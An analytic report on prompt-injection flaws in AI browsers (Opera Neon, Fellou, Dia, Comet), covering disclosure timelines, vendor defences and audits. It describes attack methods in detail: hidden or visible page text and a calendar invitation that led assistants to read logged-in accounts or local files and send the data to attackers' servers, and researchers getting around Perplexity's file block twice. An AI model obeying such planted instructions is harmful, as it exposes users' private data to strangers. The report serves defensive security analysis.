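Exploiting the flaw in Neon required only a web page and a request for a summary. In *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, Chaikin and Sahib describe hiding instructions in a page element with an opacity of zero, which made it invisible to visitors. Neon's assistant read the page's whole HTML, including the invisible parts, so the instructions went into the prompt with everything else.

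The injected instructions were to open the user's Opera account page, find her email address and send it to the researchers' server, and Neon's assistant did so. Neon is a subscription product, so an attacker could expect most of its users to be logged in to an Opera account.

The attack resembles the first half of Brave's Reddit attack on Comet, which also took the user's email address from the vendor's account page but then stole a login code. An email address alone is worth little to a thief, but the finding is serious because the assistant read a page inside the user's logged-in session and sent its contents to a stranger's site.

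Neon could have stopped this version of the attack by ignoring text that it did not display, but this would not have prevented attacks in visible text, like the one that took over Fellou.

### What Opera said about Neon's defences

On 21 October 2025, the day after it fixed the flaw, Opera published a blog post about Neon's security (Opera, 2025). The post named prompt injection as a threat and said that numerous pen-tests (penetration tests, or authorised attempts to break into a system) had made the browser safer. It didn't mention the flaw. Opera disclosed the flaw two days later in a second post, which raised the claim to "hundreds of pen-tests".

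Several of the defences in the first post would have done little against Brave's attack. Neon divides work into "Tasks", separate workspaces that cannot reach one another's tabs, but Brave's attack worked without reaching another tab because the assistant opened the account page itself. The page showed the user's details, so the assistant evidently still had access to her login.

Neon also "generally" pauses for the user's approval before actions such as a purchase or a download, but reading an account page is neither. According to the AI Agent Index, the user also approves a plan before the agent starts work. The index puts Neon at level 3 on a scale where a higher number means less involvement by the user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the paper behind the survey, puts Comet at level 4 to 5. But a plan approved before the assistant has read a page can't show the user what instructions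 the page contains. She would need to be asked again when the assistant departs from the plan.

The index also records that Neon uses a cloud sandbox for "Make", the function that builds things for the user. "Do", the function that acts on web pages, runs in the user's own browser.

Opera's strongest measure was a block that kept the assistant off high-risk pages such as banking sites. If ordinary software enforces the block, no text on a page can make the assistant bypass it. The block also weakens the claim by Brave's Chaikin and Sahib that the same attack could take card details from a user who was logged in to her bank. They did not demonstrate this, and they published ten days after Opera had described the block. However, the block protects only the sites on its list, and Opera did not say whether that list covered webmail, the target of several attacks on Comet.

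Opera said it was still exploring other measures, including limiting the assistant to a safe subset of browser functions. Such a limit would probably have stopped the attack if it had applied to summaries, because the assistant could not have opened the account page.

Opera's hundreds of pen-tests missed this simple attack, even though Brave had published a very similar one against Comet on 20 August, six weeks before Neon's launch. Opera doesn't say how many of its tests concerned injection or how often the testers repeated each one. Repetition matters because Opera later found that Brave's attack on Neon worked in about one attempt in ten, so a tester who tried it once would have had about a 90% chance of recording that Neon resisted it. The index found no published results from Opera's own safety evaluations.

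### Almost six days without a reader

Brave and Opera both published a timeline. Brave's *Security & Privacy in Agentic Browsing* (2025), the index page of its series, supplies the last date in the table. The times are in UTC.

| October 2025 | Brave's account | Opera's account |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Brave reports the flaw through Bugcrowd | The report arrives at 21:50, with a detailed proof of concept and a planned publication date of 21 October |
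| 17 | Opera closes the report as "Not Applicable" | "The system" rejects the report as a placeholder (no date given) |
| 20 | Opera says it dismissed the report by accident and asks Brave to delay publication | Staff find the report at about 11:30, write to Brave at 16:30 and release a fix at 22:17 |
| 21 | Opera confirms the fix, and Brave's test suggests that it works | At 03:29 the researchers confirm that their attack no longer works |
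| 23 | Opera publishes its account | Opera publishes its account |
| 31 | Brave publishes its account | |

The two accounts agree on the main dates but differ on who rejected the report. Opera's explanation is hard to follow. Opera says the report included a detailed proof of concept, but also that the system rejected the report for lacking detailed written steps to reproduce the attack.

Both statements can be true. If the proof of concept was a video or a link to the hostile page, and Opera checked only for written steps, it could have rejected the report as blank. Reproducing the attack also took only two steps, opening the page and asking for a summary. But anyone who looked at the evidence would have seen a working attack, so Opera's explanation makes sense only if nobody looked.

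The report was closed three days after it was submitted. An automatic filter would more likely have closed it immediately, so a person at Opera or Bugcrowd may have done it. Bugcrowd had initially closed Simonovich's HashJack report on Comet.

Opera wrote that it had fixed the flaw "on the same day", which is accurate if counted from when its staff found the report. The fix came six days and 27 minutes after the report was filed, which is still faster than most of Perplexity's repairs. Perplexity took up to 19 days to block Brave's Reddit attack and 111 days to finish its HashJack fix.

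Opera was also lucky, because its staff found the report during a routine check of rejected submissions one day before Brave planned to publish. If they had checked two days later, Neon's users could have faced a published attack without a fix. Brave was partly responsible for the narrow margin because it had given Opera only a week, while 90 days is common in the field. But it agreed to wait when Opera asked.

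Neither company says what the fix changed. Opera called it preliminary and said it was considering further restrictions, such as better separation of the user's request from untrusted page content. This suggests that the fix released on 20 October included only part of that separation or none of it. Brave reported that the flaw "appears to be patched", the same words it had used about Comet before finding that Comet was still vulnerable to that kind of attack. Its article on Neon describes no tests after 21 October.

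### What a 10% success rate means

Opera rated the flaw as low-risk, citing Neon's built-in security features and saying the attack could not consistently threaten large numbers of users. Its main evidence was that its team could reproduce the attack only 10% of the time.

The following arithmetic is illustrative. It assumes that each attempt succeeds with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. If 1,000 users open the hostile page and ask for a summary, the attacker can expect

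1,000 × 0.10 = 100

email addresses. If one user triggers such an attack seven times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52,

or about 52%. After 22 attempts it is about 90%. A user might well try again, because after a failure she would see an ordinary summary and have no reason to avoid the page.

The attacker's expected total is the same even if the failures aren't independent. For example, Neon may have always obeyed the planted text with one model and never with the others. If one user in ten had the vulnerable model, the attacker would still expect 100 addresses from 1,000 users, but a user with a resistant model would be safe however many times they asked. Opera doesn't say whether the failures in its tests were random or followed a pattern like this.

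It also doesn't say how many attempts the 10% is based on. If its team succeeded once in ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Ten successes in a hundred would narrow the range to between 5% and 18%. The figure also covers only one payload. An attacker could install Neon and revise the wording until it worked more often, as the automated attacker did in Chen and colleagues' tests.

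Opera attributes the low rate to AI models being non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different results. This explains why the attack worked only some of the time, but not why it worked in one attempt out of ten rather than nine out of ten. Opera could have repeated the test with the built-in protections switched off to show whether they lowered the rate.

Opera made a related argument in its post of 21 October, saying that a specific attack is harder to replicate reliably because Neon uses different models for different tasks. That is probably true, and it hinders an attacker who wants to rob one particular person. But an attacker who posts a page for everyone doesn't need a reliable attack, and any model that Neon adds might follow the page's instructions. In January 2026 Opera added Llama and Qwen to the models its users can choose.

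### What speaks for Opera's rating

A risk rating usually combines how likely an attack is with how much harm it does, and Opera had reasonable grounds at the time to rate both low.

The attack on Neon required the user to visit a page that the attacker had prepared. In the Reddit attack on Comet, by contrast, the payload was a comment in an ordinary thread, which people might find on their own. Adding invisible elements usually requires control over a page's code, which sites like Reddit don't give commenters. An attacker would therefore have needed to draw Neon's users to their own website or break into an existing one.

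Neon also had very few such users. It had been open for only about three weeks, to a closed group who had signed up to test an unfinished product, so the thousand victims in the calculation may have been a large share of everyone who had the browser. Opera's team had confirmed only the theft of account details such as an email address, and neither company reports that anyone used the attack against real people.

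Opera's other argument is weaker. It said the attack was harder because the user must give "the right command" after arriving on the page. That command was a request to summarise or analyse the page, which is one of the main reasons to use an AI browser.

The rating is therefore defensible for a small test group in October 2025, but it is not persuasive as a judgment of Neon's design, because the built-in features that Opera credited had let the assistant read the account page and send the address away. Opera's staff also acted as if the flaw were urgent, releasing a fix within hours and asking Brave to wait.

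### Neon after the fix

Seven weeks later, on 11 December 2025, Opera opened Neon to any subscriber, according to the browser's news page. Access was no longer restricted to a small number of users, which had limited the risk in October.

On 31 March 2026 Opera also announced MCP Connector, which lets Claude, ChatGPT and other companies' AI programs control the browser inside the user's Neon session (Opera, 2026). The feature is named after the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. IT Brief UK's *Opera Neon lets AI clients act directly in browser* (2026) reported that these programs can reach open tabs, page content and logged-in sessions. In August Opera made Neon free for users' own AI agents.

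Neowin's *Opera Neon now lets external AI agents like ChatGPT and Claude control* describes the protection as an authenticated server address that lets only authorised programs connect. This does not protect against malicious text on a web page, because an authorised assistant that reads the page in Neon can still reach the user's logged-in accounts. Opera advises caution, according to Punto Informatico, which warned that a connected AI could see the user's bank, email and social media accounts.

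Pawel Kurzelewski, Opera's head of security, recommended a stricter approach in an interview on Opera's blog. He said developers should treat AI agents like privileged human users, and compared them to tens of thousands of naive new employees. Agents should get only the access a job requires, for only as long as it takes, and a human should approve critical decisions such as deleting data or moving money. He also advised developers to assume that an attacker will sometimes take over an agent, and to limit the damage in advance. He was speaking about agents in general. An agent connected to the user's whole browsing session has much more access than most single jobs require.

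In 2026, the vendor Adversa AI published a desk review of the browser, *Opera Neon Agent Security Risks*. It gave Opera Neon 7 points for its defences, but noted that by default the assistant can access everything the user is doing in the browser, including authenticated sessions. Adversa AI did not attack the browser, so the score is weak evidence of how often an injection would work.

As of late November 2026, the most recent titles on Opera's security blog were about its VPN, flaws in Chrome and the work of its engineers. None announced another injection flaw in Neon. This is only mildly reassuring, because LayerX did not include Neon in the later test that Fellou failed.

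### Fellou: going to the page was enough

Brave published its Fellou finding on 21 October 2025, in the same article as the screenshot attack on Comet. Chaikin and Sahib found that Fellou had some resistance to hidden instructions but treated a page's visible text as trusted. The user only had to tell the assistant to go to the page, without asking for a summary or anything else about it.

When a user asked Fellou's assistant to go to a page, it opened the page and sent the visible text to the model along with the user's request. An ordinary browser opens a page without sending its text to an AI model. An agent needs that text to choose its next step, but if the user only asks to go to a page, the task is finished once the page opens. Fellou could have kept the text from the model until the user asked a question about it.

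Willison considered the attack worse than the one on Comet. As he described the demonstration, the assistant went to the user's Gmail and sent out the title of her latest email. A title can be sensitive because some services put login codes in the subject line.

The planted instructions were meant for an assistant that had been asked for a summary. Fellou's assistant followed them even though the user hadn't asked for one. The instructions also told it not to ask her for confirmation, which would have had no effect on a confirmation step enforced by ordinary software.

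The user could have read the visible text, but only after the page had loaded and the assistant had started to act. Fellou's sidebar displayed the assistant's plan to open Gmail, so the user could have intervened if she was watching closely and read faster than the assistant worked.

Brave reported the flaw to Fellou on 20 August and published it 62 days later. Its timeline for Fellou lists no reply, fix or retest. Willison could not tell from Brave's article whether Fellou had repaired the flaw. Opera asked for more time and Brave agreed, so Opera's users had a fix before Brave released any details, but Fellou's users may not have had one when the attack became public.

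LayerX reported a different attack to Fellou on 30 October, nine days after Brave's publication, according to eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI*. Its researchers had used a puzzle game on a web page to make six AI browsing products expose login credentials. Android Authority's *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* covered the results eight months later, on 30 June 2026. SecurityWeek's *‘BioShocking’ Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials* reported that Fellou had still not responded.

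Fellou may have fixed either flaw without announcing it, since small companies often release new versions without detailed notes. A change of model could also have stopped the attacks by accident. But Fellou probably hadn't solved the general problem by the end of October 2025, because LayerX found that a web page could still make its assistant give away the user's credentials.

Adversa AI's *Fellou Agent Security Risks*, another desk review, found no mention in Fellou's documentation of a filter on the page content and screenshots that its agent sends to outside services. It also found that the browser can load tools from outside sources without verifying them, which could give an attacker another way to reach the assistant.

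## How does Dia guard against injection, and has anyone tested it?

The Browser Company assumes that some injections will succeed against Dia, so it requires the user's approval before the assistant writes anything to a page. It also restricts which web addresses the assistant may fetch, a limit it added after its earlier defences failed. Nobody outside the company has published a successful injection against Dia, though no thorough test has been published.

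### What the company expects from prompting

The fullest public account of this approach is *From Arc to Dia* (Mody, 2025), a conference talk by the company's head of AI engineering. Mody starts with the simplest way to protect a model from page text, which is to wrap the text in tags and tell the model not to obey anything between them. He calls this "easily escapable". If the tags are always the same, an attacker can write a closing tag into the page, and the text after it appears to come from outside the page.

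The tags are harder to escape if the software puts its instructions in the system message, which models learn to prioritize, and the page text in a separate user message. The software can also generate new random tags for each request, so attackers cannot guess them. Mody says these measures help, but that "there are no guarantees, and prompt injections will still happen".

Random tags prevent an attacker from forging the end of the page text, but the model may still obey a sentence inside the tags. Putting page text in separate user messages also has a weakness, because the requests the assistant is supposed to obey normally arrive in user messages too. In Trail of Bits' audit, Comet's assistant often acted on page text that looked like a message from the user.

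Mody presents these as techniques a developer can try. He doesn't say which of them Dia uses or how often an injection gets past them.

### Why the Submit button is too late

Because the model can't be relied on, Mody wants the product to limit the damage. His main example is Dia's autofill tool, which uses a language model, the assistant's memory and the user's personal details to fill in web forms. An injection could make it enter private information that the form doesn't need.

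Suppose Anna asks Dia to sign her up for a hotel's newsletter, which requires only her name and email address. A fraudster runs the page and has planted text telling the assistant to add her phone number and home address. If Dia filled in the whole form and asked Anna to check it before pressing Submit, the fraudster would probably already have the data. A page's code can read its own fields as soon as anything appears in them and send the contents to its server. The same-origin policy allows this because the fields belong to the page, and honest sites do it to save drafts or suggest addresses.

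Dia therefore shows Anna the data in plain text before it writes to the form. If a newsletter is about to get her phone number, she can see that and refuse. Mody says that once the information is on the form, "it's out of your hands".

The timing of the check matters most when the attacker controls the page. An attacker who has only planted a comment on a legitimate site, as in Brave's Reddit attack, can't read that site's form fields, so a check at the Submit button would still protect the user. Dia checks earlier, which covers both cases.

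Notion's assistant had a similar flaw. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* reports that Notion saved the assistant's edits to a document before the user approved them, so an injection could send data out even if the user rejected them. Notion has since fixed this.

The review still depends on the user noticing what is wrong. Anna would probably spot an unexpected phone number, but she might miss a private detail in a long message the assistant drafted for a contact form. Mody acknowledges that the step doesn't prevent injection, but says it gives the user control and awareness.

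Dia has similar confirmation steps for sending emails and scheduling events. *Agentic Browser Security: 2025 Year-End Review*, a survey by the cloud security firm Wiz, reports that Dia has manual review for everything it writes, hides passwords from the AI, and strips instructions out of web addresses before the model sees them. Stripping those instructions would help against attacks like HashJack.

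Reading is less restricted. Dia can read Google mail and calendars, Slack messages and Notion pages without asking each time, according to Adversa AI's *Dia Browser Agent Security Risks*. The Browser Company says in *Welcome to Dia* that by default the browser avoids storing and processing data from sensitive sites. But Dia can summarise email, so the company evidently doesn't treat a connected mailbox as off limits. A hostile page and the user's private messages can therefore end up in the same prompt, and the user's data is then safe only if every way of sending it out is guarded.

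### The feature that leaked through web addresses

Even when forms, emails and events need approval, an injection could leak private data by having the browser request a web address that contains it. Mody gave this as his example of an injection, but he described it as a general risk and did not say it had affected Dia.

AVID (2026), a public database of AI failures run by a nonprofit, has an entry on a Dia tool that fetched web pages for the assistant. An injection could make the tool leak sensitive information by encoding it in the address it requested. Dia's developer first tried fixes that relied on detection, and they failed. It then removed the feature and redesigned it around URL provenance, which lets the assistant open only addresses from an approved source.

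AVID doesn't specify what the failed fixes tried to detect. They may have looked for planted instructions in the page or for private data in the outgoing address. In either case, the attacker could keep changing what the detector had to recognise. CometJacking exploited the same weakness in Perplexity's check on outgoing data.

Adversa AI adds that the company removed the feature before the beta. If so, few if any ordinary users were exposed. Adversa AI does not make clear whether it means the beta of the whole browser or of this feature.

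### What the account rests on

The story comes from the company itself, through two short summaries. AVID credits its entry to "Dia Browser". Adversa AI cites both that entry and a detailed account on Dia's security bulletins page. Both summaries probably go back to the same text by The Browser Company, so they don't confirm each other.

The Browser Company's account of the web-fetch flaw is missing from a copy of its bulletins page stored in June 2026. The copy contains *Our latest updates on Security* (2025), in which the head of security introduced the page, and a notice about a flaw unrelated to injection. It lacks a January 2026 notice about another flaw unrelated to injection, so it is probably out of date or incomplete. The company may well still publish the account.

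Without the original text, the public can't see the details of the attack, who found it, how the company tested the redesign, or exactly which addresses the new rule allows.

AVID's entry dates the report 4 March 2026, but this is probably when AVID added it, because several neighbouring entries on other companies' products have the same date. The flaw itself must be older if the company removed the feature before a beta. The entry also gives the version as 0.3.2, but AVID gives the same number for a flaw in Cline, a programming agent from a different company, so there is no reason to think it is a version of Dia.

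Software may also have written part of the summary. In *What's New in AVID*, the announcement of the database's 2026 release, Majumdar describes a new tool that turns a single web page into a finished report. Majumdar also lists The Browser Company among the sources of new entries, but doesn't say which entries the tool produced. AVID's *Database* classes the Dia entry as an "Issue", its lowest grade of evidence, which covers findings based on one or a few examples.

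Even so, the central claim is credible, since a company has little reason to invent a flaw in its own browser or to say that its first fixes failed. The claim that the redesign works deserves more caution, because only the company has reported on it.

### What URL provenance stops, and what it leaves open

Ordinary software can enforce a provenance rule without a model because it only has to check where an address came from, whereas a detector has to assess whether the address looks dangerous.

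Suppose Anna asks the assistant to compare two hotels and pastes in their web addresses. One of the pages contains planted instructions for the assistant to read her latest email and open an address on the attacker's server with the email's text added. Neither Anna nor a search supplied that address, so the software refuses to open it. Rewording the instructions or encoding the email would not help the attacker, because the assistant would still have composed the address.

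The surviving copy of the company's bulletins doesn't give the exact rule, but Anthropic has documented a similar one. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* explains that Claude may not construct addresses itself. In the October 2025 version, Claude could fetch only addresses that the user had provided or that had come from earlier searches and fetches. OpenAI has described a related check for ChatGPT.

Anthropic's rule turned out to have a gap. If the links on a fetched page count as approved, an attacker can publish a page with many links, each already complete, and have the assistant choose between them according to what it knows about the user. The assistant composes nothing, but its choice still tells the attacker something. A choice among 1,000 links conveys

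log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits,

which is enough to identify one city in a list of 1,000. Further choices can reveal more.

Ayush Paul used this gap to attack Claude. Willison (2026), who had admired the design, explains in *15th July 2026* how Paul got around it and reports that the attack revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow links it found on fetched pages, which makes the tool less useful, for example when an article continues on a second page. It is not known whether Dia's rule allows such links.

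The rule applies to fetching, so other ways of sending data out need their own protection.

| How the data could leave | Does URL provenance stop it? | What else could stop it in Dia |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens an address it has composed | Yes | |
| The assistant chooses among links the attacker prepared | Only if links on fetched pages don't count as approved | |
| The assistant fills in a form | No | The plain-text review before it writes |
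| The assistant sends an email or a calendar invitation | No | The user's approval |
| The assistant's answer contains a link, which the user clicks | Only if the rule also covers links in answers | The user checking the address |

The rule also doesn't stop the assistant from giving the user false information, because that doesn't require sending data out. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security blog post, makes this point about OpenAI's check, which covers how data gets out and is not presented as a defense against injection itself. The post also warns that developers may not apply a good safeguard everywhere. Any new Dia feature that loads something from the web would need the same rule, or data could leak out again.

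At the end of 2025, Wiz listed a stricter measure for Dia, a "navigation ban" that kept the assistant from visiting new sites on its own. But Adversa AI's later profile includes the rebuilt fetching tool. The ban may have applied only while the tool was gone, or it may cover the tabs the user sees but not pages fetched in the background.

### What outsiders have tried

Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, tried a few injections on Dia and other AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, for *Your AI browser is one malicious &lt;div&gt; away from going rogue*. The author put well-known injection texts on his LinkedIn profile, first in plain text and then encoded, and asked the browsers to summarise the page. The browsers ignored the texts and identified them as an attempt at manipulation.

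Browserbase sells isolated browser sessions as protection against injection, so a successful attack would have suited it better, which makes the reported failure a little more believable. But the author doesn't say how often he repeated each attempt, so he could have missed an attack that works only occasionally, like Brave's on Neon. He also used familiar injection texts, which vendors are likely to have tested themselves. He was trying to reach files on the user's computer, such as stored keys, which Adversa AI says Dia's assistant can't open. He did not try to get a user's email out through a form or a web address.

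LayerX, which found CometJacking, was much less favourable in November 2025, rating Dia's risk from injection as high. It argued that Dia sends the whole page to a language model when the user asks for a summary, and that models can't reliably tell the user's instructions from planted ones. Mody would probably agree with both points. But LayerX does not demonstrate an attack on Dia, and it says little about the confirmation steps meant to contain a successful injection.

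LayerX also applies findings from other browsers to Dia. Citing research on OpenAI's Atlas, it says an attacker could plant false entries in Dia's memory, but acknowledges that Dia is built differently. LayerX sells software that companies can use to monitor Dia and similar browsers, and recommends it throughout the analysis.

LayerX tested Dia against more than 100 phishing pages and found that it blocked about 46% of them, roughly the same as Chrome. Comet blocked 7% and Atlas 5.8%. The test measured how well each browser recognises known fraudulent sites, so it doesn't show how well Dia resists injection, which can also come from a legitimate site.

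Adversa AI's profile of Dia is a desk review, like its reviews of Neon and Fellou. Adversa AI gives Dia 8 points out of 15 for its defences and notes that Dia's maker documents no dedicated injection detector and relies on containment instead. It gives Dia the worst possible score for exposure to outside content, partly because of the web-fetch flaw and partly because of research on other AI agents. The overall score of 3.21 out of 10 is hard to interpret because Adversa AI labels it "Critical" at the top of the page and calls it a low risk further down.

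The profile identifies an injection route that has had little attention. Dia's users can install "Skills", which are prompts and workflows written by other users, and the browser loads them into the model's context. The assistant might be more likely to follow a malicious Skill than an instruction on a web page, because the user chose to install the Skill. Adversa AI does not report such an attack.

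### The published flaws concern the user's eyes

The two Dia flaws listed in the CVE catalogue, the international register of software vulnerabilities, are unrelated to injection. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-15032* (2026), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in Dia versions before 1.9.0 on macOS that let a site open a window with a trusted site's name in its title, which could mislead users about which site they were on. The other, CVE-2025-13132, let a site enter full screen without the usual notice, so it could draw a fake address bar. The company fixed that flaw in version 1.6.

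Both flaws let a site deceive the user, not the assistant, so neither is a prompt injection. They still matter for Dia's defences because the company relies on users to read what the browser shows them and decide whether to approve it. A site that can imitate the browser's window might also imitate its approval step or hide the real one. Nobody has reported such an attack, and both flaws are fixed.

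Dia can have injection flaws that don't appear in the CVE catalogue. Neither AVID nor Adversa AI gives a CVE number for the web-fetch flaw. Vendors often don't request one for a problem they fix before release, and prompt injection fits the catalogue badly because an attack can succeed without any single faulty line of code.

### Audits, bounties and a new owner

The Browser Company's *Keeping Dia Secure*, as of November 2026, says that independent firms assess the whole product every year and review new or high-risk features separately. Their work includes code reviews and attempts to exploit the software. The company also runs a bug bounty programme on HackerOne.

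The page doesn't name the auditors or mention injection, and the company publishes notable findings only "when appropriate". Adversa AI found no public report from a test of Dia's AI functions. The auditors may have attacked the assistant thoroughly, as Trail of Bits did with Comet, or concentrated on the conventional parts of the browser.

Atlassian bought The Browser Company in 2025, which gives Dia a larger company's resources and a stronger focus on business customers. According to Adversa AI, the business version lets administrators switch off the AI functions on particular sites, and companies can arrange for the vendor not to retain their data. Switching off the assistant on a payroll or customer database would protect that data even from unforeseen injections. The business focus also increases the harm an attack could do, because an assistant connected to a company's mail and chat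 can expose colleagues and customers as well as the user.

### Why the lack of a published attack proves little

Nobody has published an injection against Dia, which could mean that the browser is safe or that researchers haven't tried hard enough. At the start of August 2025, nobody had published one against Comet either, although Perplexity's auditors and Brave had already found injections that worked.

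How much the lack of a report should reassure anyone depends on how likely a flaw would have been to come to light. As an illustration, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a determined attacker could steal data through Dia's assistant. If researchers would have published such a flaw 90% of the time, the lack of a report lowers the chance to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If they would have published it only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to

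(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%.

The lower figure for publication is probably closer to the truth for Dia. Brave's series of disclosures in 2025 covered Comet, Fellou and Neon, and most of the other published attacks were on Comet. A researcher who reports a flaw through a bounty programme may never publish it. Some researchers may also have attacked Dia and failed, and security firms rarely write about attacks that didn't work. Failed attacks would count in Dia's favour, but nobody outside those firms can know whether there were any.

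## Could these browsers still be hijacked in 2026?

Researchers could still hijack Comet in 2026. In January, Zenity Labs, the research team of a firm that sells security for AI agents, got around a block that Perplexity had just built to keep the browser's assistant away from the user's files. Perplexity repaired the block, but Zenity Labs later got around it again. There is much less evidence about Dia, Neon and Fellou, because the researchers who named their targets that year mostly tested Comet and larger companies' products.

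Several reports published in 2026 describe attacks from 2025. Zenity Labs reported its attack on Comet's file access on 22 October 2025, the day Perplexity published its four layers of defence. LayerX published its puzzle-game attack on six AI browsing products in June 2026 but had reported it to Fellou by 30 October 2025. These attacks show how vulnerable the browsers were when the new defences arrived, and only tests on later versions can show whether the defences helped.

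### Four ways for data to cross a boundary

Trail of Bits, which had audited Comet in April 2025, published a broader study, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, on 13 January 2026. It describes successful attacks on several agentic browsers but doesn't name them, because the affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure. Readers therefore can't tell whether Comet, Dia or Neon was among them, or check whether the flaws have been fixed. Trail of Bits also doesn't say when it ran the tests.

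The study divides an agentic browser into four types of trust zone: the chat, including the assistant's working notes; the servers of outside companies, usually the model's supplier; each website the user visits; and the rest of the internet. Each of the assistant's tools can move data between these zones, and the auditors sort the dangerous movements into four classes.

| Movement | Trail of Bits' label | Example |
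|---|---|---|
| From the internet into the chat | INJECTION | The assistant reads a hostile page or PDF |
| From the user's sites into the chat | CTX_IN | The assistant reads her inbox or browsing history |
| From the chat into the user's sites | REV_CTX_IN | The assistant logs her in somewhere or changes her history |
| From the chat to the internet | CTX_OUT | The assistant opens an address that contains data from the chat |

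An injection can do harm without any of the other three. Trail of Bits planted text in a PDF and in a shared file on the programming site GitHub, and the assistant then claimed that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The planted text also included a harmless description for the assistant to show if asked for a summary, so the user had little chance of noticing the injection.

If the assistant can also send data out, the attacker can obtain the contents of the chat. If it can read the user's accounts as well, the attacker has what Willison called the lethal trifecta. In one test, the assistant opened a service where the user was logged in, read her name from the page and sent it out. In another, it used no account but searched for nearby restaurants, worked out the user's city from the personalised results and sent that out.

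The trifecta doesn't cover attacks that move from the chat into the user's sites. In the auditors' example, a user asked for a summary of a hostile page, and the assistant opened a login link on it that silently signed her in to an account the attacker controlled. She might then enter private information there, believing the account was her own. In another example, the assistant filled the user's browsing history with illegal websites. A filter that looks for private data in outgoing requests would miss both attacks. Dia's provenance rule might also allow the login link, because the attacker's page already contained the complete link.

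Some of the assistant's tools could contact only approved sites, but the auditors still got data out through the lookups a computer uses to find a site's numerical address, and through Google searches whose terms the attacker could later monitor. A list of approved sites is therefore weaker than a rule about exact addresses, since an attacker may be able to put data into a request to an approved site.

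Trail of Bits calls the basic leak of chat contents "highly effective" but gives no success rates. It also doesn't say which attacks worked in which browser, so one product may account for most of the listed attacks.

### A same-origin policy for the assistant

The auditors' main proposal is to extend the same-origin policy to the assistant. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. While the list is empty, the assistant may contact any site. Once it contains one origin, the assistant may contact only that one. With two or more, the assistant may not make any requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

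In Anna's case, the booking site would be on the list because it hosts the hotel reviews. The assistant could then open other pages on that site but not her webmail or the attacker's server, even if the model tried to follow the instructions in the planted review.

The rule would make it hard for the assistant to run errands. If Anna asked it to compare hotels on two sites, it could tell her which was cheaper but could not open a page to book it. Trail of Bits would also treat a web search as content from many origins, so the assistant could run a search but not open any of the results. Trail of Bits calls the approach flexible, which is fair for questions about a single site. A vendor could let the user approve each additional origin, but the requests would be frequent, and people learn to click through them.

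The rule also doesn't stop attacks within one site. Trail of Bits sent an Instagram user a malicious direct message, and when she asked for a summary of her messages, the assistant collected names of her contacts and snippets of conversations. If the assistant can write messages, it can send this data to the attacker on Instagram, where the rule permits requests.

In the short term, the auditors suggest running the assistant's tools in a separate browser that has none of the user's cookies. The assistant would then lose access to the user's accounts, and much of what the vendors advertise would stop working unless the user logged in again for each task. The auditors also suggest showing the user the exact text that goes to the model, although they expect people to approve long documents without reading them and call the result "security theater".

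Trail of Bits also discusses conventional bugs. It says many agentic browsers run on builds of Chromium, the open-source code base behind Google Chrome and most of its rivals, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. Once a patch is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw and exploit browsers that haven't adopted the patch.

An attacker normally has to lure a person to the page that exploits such a flaw, but in an agentic browser, text planted elsewhere can send the assistant there. A successful exploit often gives the attacker control of only the process that displays one page, which Chromium isolates from the rest of the system. But that process may also exchange messages with the assistant, and if the assistant's software trusts them, the attacker can send requests that appear to come from the user. The auditors concentrated on the AI-specific flaws. They don't report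 trying such a combination or say which browsers were behind on updates.

### A meeting invitation that opened the user's files

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on Comet that began with a calendar invitation to a job interview. The invitation had plausible names, an agenda and a time. The attacker put instructions for the assistant far below these details in the description, where few people would scroll. Comet followed the instructions when the user asked it to accept the meeting.

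The planted text claimed that the usual accept button was broken and directed the assistant to a page on the researchers' own site. More instructions there presented the next steps as a kind of game. A button on the page led to the folders on the user's computer. The assistant searched them, opened a file of made-up credentials and then requested a web address on the researchers' server, with what it had read included in the address.

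A user can open files on their computer by entering the file's location in the browser's address bar, but an ordinary web page can't do this. Comet's assistant could, because it operated the browser as the user would. TechRepublic's *Perplexity AI Browser Flaw Could Let Calendar Invites Access Local Files* reported that Zenity's technology chief, Michael Bargury, told The Register that Perplexity had not restricted the assistant's access to the file system.

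The assistant merged the user's request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan, which Zenity Labs calls "intent collision." Accepting a meeting never requires searching the user's documents, so the search would have been easy to catch with Brave's proposed check of each action against the original request.

The attack was easy to miss partly because it ran in Comet's side panel while the user still saw her calendar. In one version the assistant warned her only after it had sent the data, and in another it gave no warning. The late warning could mean that the assistant was able to act before Perplexity's detector returned a result, which the company's researchers had not clearly ruled out. But the warning may have come from the assistant itself, not the detector.

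The researchers developed the invitation on their own copy of Comet, with one Google account for the attacker and one for the victim. They revised the text until it worked across many harmless requests, and they say an attacker could then use it on a real target in a single attempt. They don't publish a success rate. But the same procedure defeated Perplexity's newest detector in the company's own benchmark, and the calendar attack shows that an outsider can follow it without special access.

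Zenity calls the attack "zero-click", although, as with Straiker's malicious email, the user has to give the assistant a task first.

### A block that failed twice

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Zenity reports the attack |
| 21 November 2025 | Bugcrowd raises the report to its highest severity |
| 4 December 2025 | Perplexity acknowledges the flaw and says it is working on a fix |
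| 23 January 2026 | Perplexity releases a first fix |
| 27 January 2026 | Zenity finds the original route closed but reaches the files another way |
| 11 February 2026 | Perplexity releases a second fix |
| 13 February 2026 | Zenity's tests show that the second fix works |
| 3 March 2026 | Zenity (2026) announces the findings |
| No date given | Zenity gets around the block again |

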